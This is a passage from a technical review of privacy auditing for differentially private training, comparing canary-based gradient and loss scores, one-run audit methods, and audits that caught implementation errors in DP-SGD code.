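The 2019 argument would then apply, and the loss would be enough. Real private training doesn't meet these conditions, because clipping changes the direction of the summed gradient and training stops early. In a direction with curvature 0.0001, a run with a learning rate of 1 takes about 10,000 steps for the effect of its starting point to fade, four times as long as the 2,500-step runs audited in 2023.

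The loss is also enough in the opposite case, where the loss has no curvature at all. If the canary's loss is linear with gradient g, then ℓ(w) = ⟨g, w⟩ plus a constant. Substituting the DP-SGD updates gives

ℓ(w_T) = ℓ(w_0) − (η / qN) · Σ_t ⟨g, G_t⟩

The final loss is the summed gradient score with its sign reversed and its scale changed. The linear-loss theorem reduces the final model to this same score, so access to the weights gives no advantage over the loss alone.

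In a neural network, the canary's gradient changes during training. Let w̄ be a typical final model and h the canary's gradient there. For final models close to w̄,

ℓ(w_T) ≈ ℓ(w̄) + ⟨h, w_T − w̄⟩

The final loss reflects movement of the weights only along h, the canary's gradient at the end of training, but the canary pushed the weights along the gradient it had at each step.

In the earlier run of 100 steps with a noise multiplier of 10, the canary enters every batch. Suppose its clipped gradient has length C throughout but turns by 90 degrees halfway, and the canary does not affect the ordinary gradients. If C is 1 and movement is measured in the units of the noisy sums, the canary moves the weights by 50 in each of two perpendicular directions. The accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 100 in each direction.

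| Auditor scores | μ | Epsilon at delta 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Every update, along the gradient at that step | 1 | 4.4 |
| Final weights, along the diagonal between the two directions | 0.71 | About 3 |
| Final loss | 0.5 | 2.0 |

In this example, hiding the intermediate models accounts for the drop from 4.4 to 3, and using the loss instead of the weights accounts for the rest of the decrease.

A shorter final gradient reduces the canary's effect on the loss and the noise in equal proportion, so it does not by itself weaken the loss score. But the approximation above becomes inaccurate when h is close to zero, which could happen if the final model assigns the canary's label a probability close to 1. The curvature of the loss then matters more, and noise accumulated across all the weights can change the loss by more than the canary does.

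To benefit from the final weights, the auditor must know which direction to examine. Comparing the average weights of models trained with and without the canary would not reveal it. In the example, the canary shifts the weights by only 0.71 times the standard deviation of the noise in a single weight. With a million weights and 500 models on each side, the noise in the estimated direction would be about 63 times that standard deviation, so the estimate would be almost entirely noise. Using the loss requires no such search because the loss already measures movement along the canary's final gradient. The coordinate score of Cebere and colleagues doesn't require one either, because the auditor chooses the direction before training.

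For an input canary, an auditor with the starting weights could average the canary's clipped gradients at the first and last models, then project the total change in the weights onto that average. In the example, this recovers the full 0.71, but a real gradient may change direction many times during training.

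## Does the advantage survive when only one model is trained?

Many of the audits described so far needed hundreds or thousands of trained models, which few developers could afford for a large network. A one-run audit instead plants many canaries in a single training run. With one run, the gradient score keeps most of its power, while the loss score becomes even weaker. On the same kind of image classifier, trained from scratch at a theoretical epsilon of 8, one-run audits have produced epsilon estimates of up to 6.7 with gradient scores and less than 1 with loss scores.

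### From correct guesses to a lower limit

In the one-run audit of Steinke and colleagues, described earlier, the auditor includes each of m canaries by coin flip and then guesses from the scores which were included. Suppose the auditor makes r guesses and abstains on the remaining canaries. If the algorithm is differentially private with a delta of zero, then for any number v,

Pr[at least v correct guesses] ≤ Pr[Binomial(r, e^ε / (1 + e^ε)) ≥ v]

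A fair coin flip decides whether each canary is in the data, so the odds before training are even. Under differential privacy, the output can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so a guess based on the output is right with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). Because the coin flips are independent, the same limit holds even for someone who knows which of the other guesses were right, and the guesses count as if they came from separate training runs. The limit cannot be tightened for algorithms in general, because an algorithm that reports each coin flip truthfully with exactly this probability reaches it.

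The auditor reports the largest epsilon that the number of correct guesses rules out at 95% confidence. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to an epsilon of 2.20, but with 90 correct guesses out of 100, the auditor can certify only 1.63. With a perfect score, the auditor can certify 3.5 from 100 guesses and 7.4 from 5,000, so an audit with 5,000 canaries cannot certify an epsilon of 8.

A positive δ adds a term of at most 2mδ to the right-hand side. For m = 5,000 canaries and δ = 10⁻⁵, that maximum is 0.1, twice the 5% error the auditor allows. The exact term is much smaller in practice, but it grows with the number of canaries.

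### Gradient scores from one run

Steinke and colleagues audited a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 Dirac canaries and the summed gradient score. The empirical epsilon was 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 at theoretical epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8. At a theoretical epsilon of 8, the canaries lowered the model's test accuracy from 78% to 76%.

The figure of 3.5 is about as much as this method can return, so the gap between it and 8 is not evidence that the transcript leaks less than the theory allows. With the usual settings for this model, an included canary's score is on average 1.56 standard deviations higher than an excluded one's. An auditor who guesses only on the 250 or so most extreme scores among the 5,000 canaries would typically get three or four wrong, which certifies about 3.4.

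At a theoretical epsilon of 1, the same calculation gives about 0.4, less than the published 0.7. Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, so part of the 0.7 probably comes from this selection.

More canaries gave higher white-box estimates, with diminishing returns. A larger set reduces sampling error and contains more extreme scores to guess on. Varying the number of steps between 1 and 1,000 made no clear difference when the noise was set to keep the theoretical epsilon the same. Adding ordinary examples also made no clear difference.

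### What guessing cannot detect

Repeated training can in principle find the true epsilon of any algorithm, given the right datasets and enough runs. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that one run sometimes cannot, even with unlimited canaries and the best possible guesses. They give three algorithms that offer no differential privacy at all and yet pass a one-run audit:

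- One publishes a single record chosen at random. The auditor learns everything about that record and nothing about the others, so most guesses are coin flips.
- Another publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise nothing. A single run will probably show nothing.
- The last takes one bit from each person and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Someone who knew all the other bits could work out the remaining one, but the auditor has randomised them all.

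Keinan and colleagues call the problem in the last example interference. Differential privacy protects against an adversary who knows every other record, but a one-run auditor has to guess many unknown records at once. Keinan and colleagues prove that a one-run audit converges to the true epsilon only if the number of canaries that leak nearly the full epsilon grows without limit.

When DP-SGD is audited with one Dirac canary per coordinate, the canaries do not interfere with one another, and the main obstacle is that the most revealing scores are rare. At a theoretical epsilon of 8 and a delta of 10⁻⁵, only about one included canary in 30,000 would have a score extreme enough to reveal the full epsilon, so an auditor with 2,500 included canaries would probably see none.

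A small model may also have too few coordinates to give each canary its own. Keinan and colleagues simulated DP-SGD with 1,000 coordinates, 100 steps, a sampling rate of 0.1 and a theoretical epsilon of 2. With 100 guesses, the average lower limit on epsilon rose from 0.49 with one canary per coordinate to 0.62 with eight, although the auditor could then see only each group's total contribution. As more canaries shared each coordinate, the interference between them eventually outweighed the benefit of having more to choose from.

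They also propose an adaptive audit, in which the auditor learns the right answer after each guess and uses it to make the next. Once the auditor knows whether some canaries on a coordinate were present, the rest are easier to guess. They prove that this audit's lower limit is still valid. In a simulation of a single step that used every included canary, the ordinary audit's results fell once there were more than five canaries per coordinate, while the adaptive audit's kept rising.

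### Using the shape of the scores

The binomial bound has to hold for every differentially private algorithm, so it ignores what is known about Gaussian noise. In 2024 Saeed Mahloujifar, Luca Melis and Kamalika Chaudhuri published a sharper analysis, *Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run*, that uses the whole curve of possible errors. Boglioni, Liu and colleagues set out the procedure in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025):

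1. Put the canaries into random pairs and include one canary from each pair.
2. After training, compare the two scores in each pair. Guess that the canary with the higher score was included, and guess only for the pairs with the largest differences.
3. For a range of candidate epsilons, take the error curve that the algorithm would have at that epsilon.
4. Calculate how likely the observed number of correct guesses could be under each curve. Report the highest epsilon that this test rules out.

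*Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run* improves the one-run audit by inferring rare errors from common ones, much as the Gaussian conversion does with repeated runs. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) also models the algorithm through its error curve. It treats each coin flip as a bit sent through a noisy channel, and reports better lower limits for DP-SGD than the earlier one-run method. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) reports tight results for several common private algorithms, whereas the binomial method had been tight only when delta was zero.

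All of these methods still turn each score into a guess, which discards how extreme the score was. Agrawal and colleagues instead fit a Gaussian to the scores of the included canaries and another to those of the excluded ones. Their score is the sum of the per-step observations divided by √T. In units of the clipping norm, its distribution is

absent: mean 0, variance σ²

present: mean q√T, variance σ² + q(1 − q)

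The score's variance is larger when the canary is present because the number of batches containing it is random. With 2,500 steps, a sampling rate of 0.0819 and a noise multiplier of 2.62, the score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.62 without the canary, and a mean of 4.10 and a standard deviation of 2.64 with it.

These formulas justify the Gaussian shape, but the auditor estimates the two means and two standard deviations from the observed scores rather than calculating them from the sampling rate and noise multiplier. The auditor then builds a joint 95% confidence region for all four parameters, calculates epsilon for every pair of Gaussians in the region, and reports the lowest value.

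At a theoretical epsilon of 8, Agrawal and colleagues obtained an audited epsilon of 6.65 from one run with 5,000 Dirac canaries. On the same task, the pair-based method gave 4.70 and the binomial method 3.33. Their auditor did better with 100 canaries than the other two did with nearly 2,500.

The exact Gaussians in the formulas above would give an epsilon of about 7.5. The remaining half is lost by using the plain sum of the observations instead of the best statistic. Most of the drop from 7.5 to 6.65 is probably sampling error. The true standard deviations differ by only half a percent, but estimating each one from 2,500 scores gives an error of about 1.4%. These errors matter because the calculation extends both curves far into their tails.

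The lower limit is valid only if the canary gradient has full length and the background is quiet, two of the conditions given earlier. A Dirac canary guarantees the full length, and the comparison with simulated scores supports the assumption of a quiet background. The confidence statement also requires the scores to behave like independent draws from two Gaussians.

The Gaussian shape is only approximate for included canaries, because a count of batches is not Gaussian. Agrawal and colleagues estimate the error at about 2 × 10⁻⁸ in the relevant part of the tail, far below the delta of 10⁻⁵. Their estimate keeps only the leading term of a series, but the next term is even smaller at these settings. The confidence region is a weaker point, because they used a bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores and approaches its stated coverage only as the number of scores grows. Their alternative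 region is valid for any number of Gaussian scores but gives lower estimates.

At a theoretical epsilon of 8, the estimates also fall as the batch size shrinks, from 6.68 with batches of 4,096 to 6.11 with 2,048 and 4.52 with 1,024. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the canary appearing less often. The choice of score probably matters too, because a smaller batch needs less noise for the same epsilon, and the plain sum loses more information when there is less noise. If so, an auditor could recover some of the difference by summing the log-likelihood ratios instead.

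### All updates against the final weights in federated training

Unlike the audits above, *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of canary to compare access to the transcript with access to the final weights. It audits federated learning with a privacy guarantee that covers all of one user's data instead of a single example.

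The audit adds 1,000 canary users to the population. Each canary is given a random direction and sends an update of maximum length in that direction whenever it is selected. Random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the canaries barely interfere with one another or with real users. Adding them lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The auditor scores the final weights by the cosine between the canary's direction and the final model, and the transcript by the highest cosine between that direction and any single round's update. The auditor then fits Gaussians to the scores and computes epsilon from them. The cosines between the final model and canaries left out of training follow a known distribution. There is no such formula for the highest cosine over all rounds, so the auditor also tracks 1,000 canaries left out of training.

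One model predicted the next word in posts from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. It had 4.1 million weights and trained for 2,048 rounds, and each of 341,000 users took part once. The other recognised handwritten characters from the EMNIST dataset and made five training passes over its 3,383 users.

| Data | Noise multiplier | Theoretical epsilon | Estimate from all updates | Estimate from final weights |
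|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.0986 | 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.2317 | 30 | 2.69 | 0.57 |
| EMNIST | 0.16 | 33.8 | 17.9 | 1.20 |
| EMNIST | 0.195 | 24.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| EMNIST | 0.315 | 12.0 | 1.50 | 0.74 |

These estimates have no formal guarantee, and one of them is 382 where the limit is 300. Andrew and colleagues also calculated 95% lower limits from error counts. These lower limits cannot exceed 6.24 with this many canaries. For Stack Overflow at a theoretical epsilon of 100, they were 5.05 from all updates and 0.69 from the final weights, so using all updates still gives the higher value without the fitted Gaussians for included canaries.

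The gap is wide because each Stack Overflow canary appears in only one of 2,048 rounds and the noise in each round is light. At a noise multiplier of 0.0986, the canary shifts that round's update by ten standard deviations, which an auditor with the transcript can easily detect. The final weights contain the same shift plus the noise from all 2,048 rounds, so the shift is only 0.22 standard deviations of the accumulated noise. This calculation, which treats the model as linear, predicts epsilons of about 2.0, 0.95 and 0.4 for the three Stack Overflow rows, close to the estimates from the final weights.

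With more noise, the auditor with the transcript also has difficulty. At a multiplier of 0.2317, the canary shifts its round by 4.3 standard deviations, while the largest of 2,048 noise values is typically about 3.4, so the canary's round often doesn't stand out. The estimate drops to 2.69. The theoretical value of 30 applies to an adversary who knows which round to examine, so some of the difference may be real protection from not knowing the round, and some may come from using the highest cosine as the score.

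### Loss scores from one run

A loss score does not isolate each canary's effect in a separate coordinate. Every canary trains the same network, so the final loss on one can depend on which others were present. Steinke and colleagues found that black-box estimates did not rise steadily with the number of canaries. A small set gave too few guesses to support a high estimate, and they suggest that with a large set the network lacked the capacity to memorise all the canaries. Adding ordinary training examples lowered the black-box estimates considerably, though it had not affected the white-box audit.

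Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, varied the mix of canaries and ordinary images while keeping the size of the training set fixed. Most estimates were higher when half the training images were canaries than when all of them were, though a few were lower. With only canaries, the standard loss score gave an estimate of 0.24 for 5,000 training images and 0.10 for 20,000. The total amount of training data may therefore matter more than the share of canaries in it.

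Boglioni and colleagues tried to design better images. Their method repeats four steps 500 times:

1. Split 1,000 canary images at random into included and excluded halves.
2. Train a small network on ordinary data and the included half, without privacy noise.
3. Calculate how a change to each canary pixel would affect the difference in final loss between the two halves. This derivative, called a metagradient, passes through the entire training run.
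4. Adjust the pixels so that the network has a lower loss on included canaries and a higher loss on excluded ones.

Optimising 1,000 canaries takes 96 to 120 hours on one A100 GPU, but an auditor can reuse them for other networks and values of epsilon. A peer reviewer suggested a simpler method, which adjusts each image to maximise the length of its gradient in an already trained network. The table compares these canaries with the white-box results on Wide ResNets trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, at a theoretical epsilon of 8.

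| Score | Canaries | Binomial method | Pair-based method | Gaussian fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed gradient score | 5,000 Dirac canaries | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Final loss | 1,000 ordinary images | 0.29 | 0.41 | – |
| Final loss | 1,000 mislabelled images | 0.31 | 0.23 | – |
| Final loss | 1,000 metagradient images | 0.39 | 0.73 | – |
| Final loss | 1,000 maximum-gradient images | 0.59 | 0.97 | – |

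The smaller number of canaries does not explain the low values for the loss. If the final loss separated included from excluded canaries as well as the gradient score does, 1,000 canaries would give about 2.7 with the binomial method. The comparison still changes both the access and the canaries, so the transcript may not account for the whole gap.

The white-box auditor also benefits from knowing how the score should be distributed. The formulas of Agrawal and colleagues describe how a sum of noisy updates is distributed, but no comparable result exists for the final loss of a neural network.

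Fine-tuning a pre-trained network raised the pair-based estimates to 1.21 for metagradient images and 1.79 for maximum-gradient images. On two datasets of greyscale images, the metagradient method usually did better than the maximum-gradient method. At a theoretical epsilon of 1, neither method had a consistent advantage over ordinary or mislabelled images.

Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, address the influence of canaries on one another directly. For least-squares regression, they show that adding a canary with features x₁ changes the loss on another with features x₂ by an amount proportional to

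x₁ᵀ K⁻¹ x₂

where K is the matrix XᵀX for the training features X. If this product is zero, the canaries do not interfere. In a neural network, the last layer fits a similar linear model to the features that the earlier layers compute, so the authors look for images whose features there are perpendicular.

The method first selects training images that strongly affect their own loss but barely affect the loss on the other selected images, then adjusts their pixels with a penalty for overlapping features. Because it assumes the canaries interfere little with each other, it can update one model trained on all of them instead of training a new one for every random split.

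In the main tests, which used models trained without DP-SGD, the new canaries were easier to detect and much faster to make. At a 5% false positive rate on CIFAR-10, the auditor detected 31% of them, compared with 22% of mislabelled images and 15% of metagradient images. Making them took 1.2 hours. Without the penalty for overlap, detection fell to 11%.

In an audit of models trained with differential privacy, however, the new canaries and the metagradient canaries gave comparable results. Perhaps interference is no longer the main limit on detection once DP-SGD adds noise. Dagréou and colleagues leave open whether better canaries can close the gap between one-run and repeated-training audits.

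Liu and colleagues keep ordinary images as canaries and improve the score instead. Some images are easier than others, so ranking canaries by raw loss partly ranks them by difficulty. They train another network on held-out images to predict the mean and standard deviation of the audited model's score for each image. The new score is the canary's percentile in that predicted distribution.

With 47,500 training images and 5,000 canaries, this raised the average estimate from 0.21 to 0.25, using whichever of the binomial and pair-based methods did better in each run. With 20,000 training images, all canaries, the estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.27. Liu and colleagues do not list the theoretical epsilon beside these results, so the results are better evidence of relative improvement than of how close the audit comes to that limit.

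## Which implementation errors does each kind of audit catch?

An audit exposes an implementation error when its empirical epsilon exceeds the claimed one. Suppose the claimed epsilon is 8 and a mistake in the code raises the true value to 12. An audit that recovers only half of the true epsilon returns 6, which is below the claim and so doesn't reveal the mistake. The errors an audit can catch therefore depend on how tight it is, and also on which parts of the training code it tests.

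### Errors in clipping and noise

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues planted three errors in DP-SGD code for CIFAR-10 and audited single steps using the updates and gradient canaries. The claimed epsilon was 1.27 at a delta of 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to a noise multiplier of 3 for a step that always includes the canary.

One version of the code clipped the average gradient of the batch instead of each example's gradient, so one very large gradient could dominate the average. Every method of calculating epsilon detected this error. The Gaussian conversion gave an empirical epsilon above 35, showing that the code offered no real protection. The direct conversion gave less than 10 with every confidence interval used, because the number of scores limits how large an epsilon it can return.

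Another version drew its noise from only 100 random seeds, so only 100 noise vectors were possible. The Gaussian conversion detected this error, as did the direct conversion with a Katz interval, but the direct conversion with Clopper-Pearson or Bayesian intervals missed it. Nasr and colleagues point to a similar mistake in a DP-SGD example for JAX, a numerical computing library, where the code reused a seed for different groups of weights. A gradient score understates how serious the 100-seed error is, because someone who knows the code can generate all 100 vectors and subtract the right one, removing the noise completely.

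The last version added too little noise. Developers can easily do this when they adjust the noise to the batch size, or when several machines each add noise to their own average before combining the results. The Gaussian conversion detected the error when the true epsilon was 1.57, which means a noise multiplier of about 2.5, or a sixth below the intended value. The other methods missed it even at an epsilon of 2.17, where the noise was nearly 40% too small. All the methods used scores from the same kind of access, so the choice of conversion caused the misses.

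The Gaussian conversion is safer for finding bugs than for measuring a leak. Correct code would produce Gaussian scores in this test, so a valid limit would rarely exceed 1.27. A higher value is evidence of a bug, even if the bug has changed the shape of the scores. In that case, though, the value may be a poor estimate of the true epsilon. False alarms are possible because Nasr and his co-authors chose the threshold on the same scores they used to count errors. A developer who finds a value a few tenths above 1.27 should confirm it with a threshold chosen on separate scores.

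### Errors in the settings of a run

The step-level audit extends its result to a whole run by using a privacy accountant with the sampling rate and number of steps that the developer reports. It cannot detect an error in either number. A score summed over a complete run, with the canary included in batches by the code's own sampling, reflects the actual sampling rate and number of steps.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this in 2026 by planting three errors in training with a claimed epsilon of 8. The table compares the lower limits from their Gaussian fit with those from the two older one-run methods.

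| Planted error | True epsilon | Binomial method | Pair-based method | Gaussian fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise set for half the actual clipping norm | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps, same noise | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the accounted sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The Gaussian fit caught all three errors, the pair-based method missed only the doubled number of steps, and the binomial method caught none. The binomial method could not have caught any of them, because the highest epsilon it can report with 5,000 canaries is 7.4, which does not exceed the claimed epsilon. A developer who uses it to catch these errors needs more canaries or a lower claimed epsilon.

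Halving the noise leaks more than doubling the sampling rate, but the audit gives almost the same result for both. Each error roughly doubles the distance between the scores of included and excluded canaries, from about 1.6 to 3.1 standard deviations. The plain sum misses more of the leak when there is less noise, so the audit falls further short of 22.0 for the halved noise than of 18.9 for the doubled sampling rate. A step-level audit that relied on the developer's settings would have caught only the halved noise.

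### A false claim exposed by the final loss

The best-known audit to refute a published claim used only finished models. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) examined the code for Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that clips the signals passing through each layer instead of each example's complete gradient. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.21, about 30 times better than the state of the art.

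The audit followed the valid procedure for a repeated-training audit:

1. Take each of the first 25 MNIST test images, mislabel it and add a checkerboard pattern in one corner. Train 1,000 models with each image, and keep the image that gives the highest lower limit on epsilon.
2. Train 2,000 new models, half of them with this canary, and choose the loss threshold that best separates the two groups. The threshold was 2.64.
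3. Discard all these models. Train 100,000 models with the canary and 100,000 without it, and count how many have a loss on the canary below the threshold.

The loss fell below the threshold in 4,922 of the models trained with the canary and 174 of those trained without it. Clopper-Pearson limits and the direct conversion turn these counts into a lower bound of 2.79 on epsilon, at a confidence level high enough to make chance an implausible explanation.

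The cause was an error in the noise scale. The code averaged the loss over the batch, which divided each example's gradient by the batch size before clipping. It then also divided the assumed maximum influence of an example by the batch size, so the noise was too small by a factor of 4,096. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes. The developers accepted the finding and began to increase the noise.

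The audit succeeded only because the claimed epsilon was low. Even without allowing for sampling error, the counts give an epsilon of only 3.3. If the developers had claimed 4, auditing the same 200,000 models would not have disproved the claim, even though the noise was thousands of times too small. A different conversion can help a black-box audit catch a gross error at a higher claimed epsilon, as the high estimates from the 2023 black-box audit without noise show.

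Tramèr and colleagues also suggest a check that needs no attack, and the original code failed it. If one example can change the summed gradient by at most s, the sum for a batch of B examples cannot be longer than B times s.

### Batches formed by shuffling

Nasr and colleagues warn that their step-level audit would probably miss a biased method of forming batches, because the auditor chooses where the canary goes instead of using the developer's sampling code to place it.

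Many developers shuffle the data into equal-sized batches, which run faster, but report the epsilon for independent sampling. Shuffling puts the canary in exactly one batch per pass over the data, and an adversary can exploit that certainty.

*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* measured the effect in 2024 with a likelihood ratio computed from the transcript. The auditor controlled every gradient in one simulated pass of 100 steps with a noise multiplier of 1. The audit returned an epsilon of 4.01, while the epsilon for independent sampling was 0.73.

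An auditor with only the final model from such a run could not have found this violation if the loss were linear. The canary adds exactly 1 to a total whose noise has a standard deviation of 10, which gives a μ of 0.1 and an epsilon of about 0.34. The extra leak comes from differences between steps, and summing the steps hides those differences.

The researchers trained small networks on 10,000 clothing images in batches of 100, at a reported epsilon of 1. Even with the transcript, an auditor who inserted only the canary's gradient found no violation. When the auditor also inserted an opposing gradient into every batch that lacked the canary, the empirical epsilon was 3.46. In runs without the canary, an empty record took its place, and its batch received no opposing gradient either. The auditor could therefore pick out that batch in both cases and only had to decide whether it contained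 the canary or the empty record. With batches of 1,000, the same audit gave an empirical epsilon of 0.96, which is below the reported value, so it found no violation.

The researchers also simulated 101 combinations of settings from two papers on private image classifiers and language models. They did not train the models, and they gave the auditor control of all the gradients. In two thirds of the settings, the audit found substantially more leakage than the reported epsilon allowed. The largest excess was for a language model with a reported epsilon of 3, where the audit returned 12.7. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, the excess was at most about 2%. These results refute the reported guarantees for shuffled training, but they do not measure how much the published models leaked about real examples.

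Such audits need many observations because nobody knows the exact error curve for shuffled batches, so the auditor has to convert error rates directly to epsilon. In a test with a CIFAR-10 network, 1,000 models were enough to show that the errors did not fit the curve for independent sampling, but it took 10,000 models to contradict the reported epsilon of 1.

Some code shuffles records only within blocks. At a reported epsilon of 0.1, the estimate was 0.09 when all 10,000 records were shuffled together and 0.29 when they were shuffled within blocks of 1,000. Other code forms the batches first and then shuffles their order, so the canary is always batched with the same records. An auditor who controls those records' gradients can make that batch unmistakable, which raised the estimate to 1.00. An auditor who controls at most one gradient per batch cannot distinguish this mistake from ordinary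 shuffling. A search of public code found about 290 files that shuffle after forming the batches and 10,800 that use the correct order, mostly for training without differential privacy.

### Leakage outside the canary's direction

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published a corrected analysis that addresses only the division by the batch size and leaves the sampling and the noise unchanged.

If the code divides by the expected batch size, qN, adding the canary changes the divisor to q(N + 1). This multiplies the standard deviation of the noise in every coordinate of the released update by N/(N + 1). The usual proof uses only the canary's direction, but with this division the canary affects every direction.

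A single coordinate reveals almost nothing about such a small change in width, but a model has many coordinates. An estimate of a standard deviation from n coordinates has a relative error of about 1/√(2n). If the adversary can subtract the other examples' gradients, one update therefore has approximately

μ ≈ √(2n) / N

For four examples and 100 weights, μ is about 3. For 60,000 examples and 1.5 million weights, it is about 0.03 per step. A gradient score misses nearly all of this leak because it measures only one direction. Auditors also often calculate the score from the noisy sum before the division.

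Wang and colleagues instead test all the coordinates together. For every possible batch, the auditor subtracts the known gradients from the update and rescales the remainder by the noise expected under each of the two datasets. A statistical test then checks whether the rescaled values look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian, and the auditor combines the test results to guess which dataset the code used.

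The researchers ran 10,000 trials per setting, each with one update. For real images, they compared datasets of four and five examples because the computation required for the test grows quickly with dataset size. They found excess leakage in four implementations, but for three of these they rebuilt the code on a version of Opacus that matched the published description, so those results may not apply to the original code.

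The evidence for large datasets is theoretical. With all 60,000 MNIST images, the corrected guarantee for code that divides by the expected batch size was still noticeably weaker than the usual one. But the new bound is exact only at a sampling rate of 1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that at lower rates, a weaker guarantee indicates only a potential violation. A developer can avoid the problem by dividing by a constant chosen without reference to the dataset, because dividing both possible sums by the same number reveals nothing new.

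### Access and cost

A developer with the source code can find some errors without estimating probabilities at all. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, describe a "gray-box" method that runs the code on two neighbouring datasets:

1. During the run on one dataset, record the input, settings and output of every operation that adds noise, along with the state of the random number generator.
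2. During the run on the other dataset, restore that state and return the recorded outputs instead of new ones.
3. Compare the inputs. If they differ by more than the code's declared limit, the code has underestimated one example's influence.
4. Check that everything outside the noise operations is identical. Any difference means that private data has reached a part of the code that the proof assumes it cannot affect.

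Returning the recorded outputs keeps the two runs in step, so a difference between them points to the faulty line. The method found 13 violations in 12 libraries, including Opacus. According to Wang and colleagues, the Opacus audit found an epsilon of about 2.5 on a small dataset where the library reported 1.2, but found no such gap on large datasets. Recent versions of Opacus round the expected batch size down to a whole number before dividing by it, and one extra example can change that number.

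The basic replay check assumes that the noise operations are correct, so it would not detect noise drawn from only 100 seeds if the declared settings were right. For untrusted operations, the method includes a slower test that runs each operation many times on its recorded inputs.

| Check | Access it needs | Amount of computation | Example of an error it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-level gradient score | Every update; inserted gradients | 2 training runs | Noise a sixth too small |
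| One-run Gaussian fit | Every update; 5,000 inserted gradients | 1 training run | Doubled sampling rate |
| Final loss | Finished models' loss on one image | 1,000 models would have been enough | Noise 4,096 times too small |
| Likelihood ratio for shuffling | Every update; an inserted gradient in each batch | 10,000 to 1 million observations | Shuffled batches reported as independent samples |
| Test of all coordinates | Single updates; all the other examples | 10,000 updates per setting | Division that depends on the dataset |
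| Replay | Source code and random state | 2 runs on small test data | Underestimated influence of one example |

The final-loss audit needs the least access, but its running time depends heavily on how long the model takes to train. Tramèr and colleagues trained more than 250,000 models in 50 hours on eight GPUs, and estimate that the 1,000 needed to refute the claim at 99% confidence would have taken about eight hours on one GPU. Each of these small digit classifiers took half a minute to train. If a model takes a day, 1,000 runs would occupy the same hardware for almost three years, while the step-level audit would need two days.
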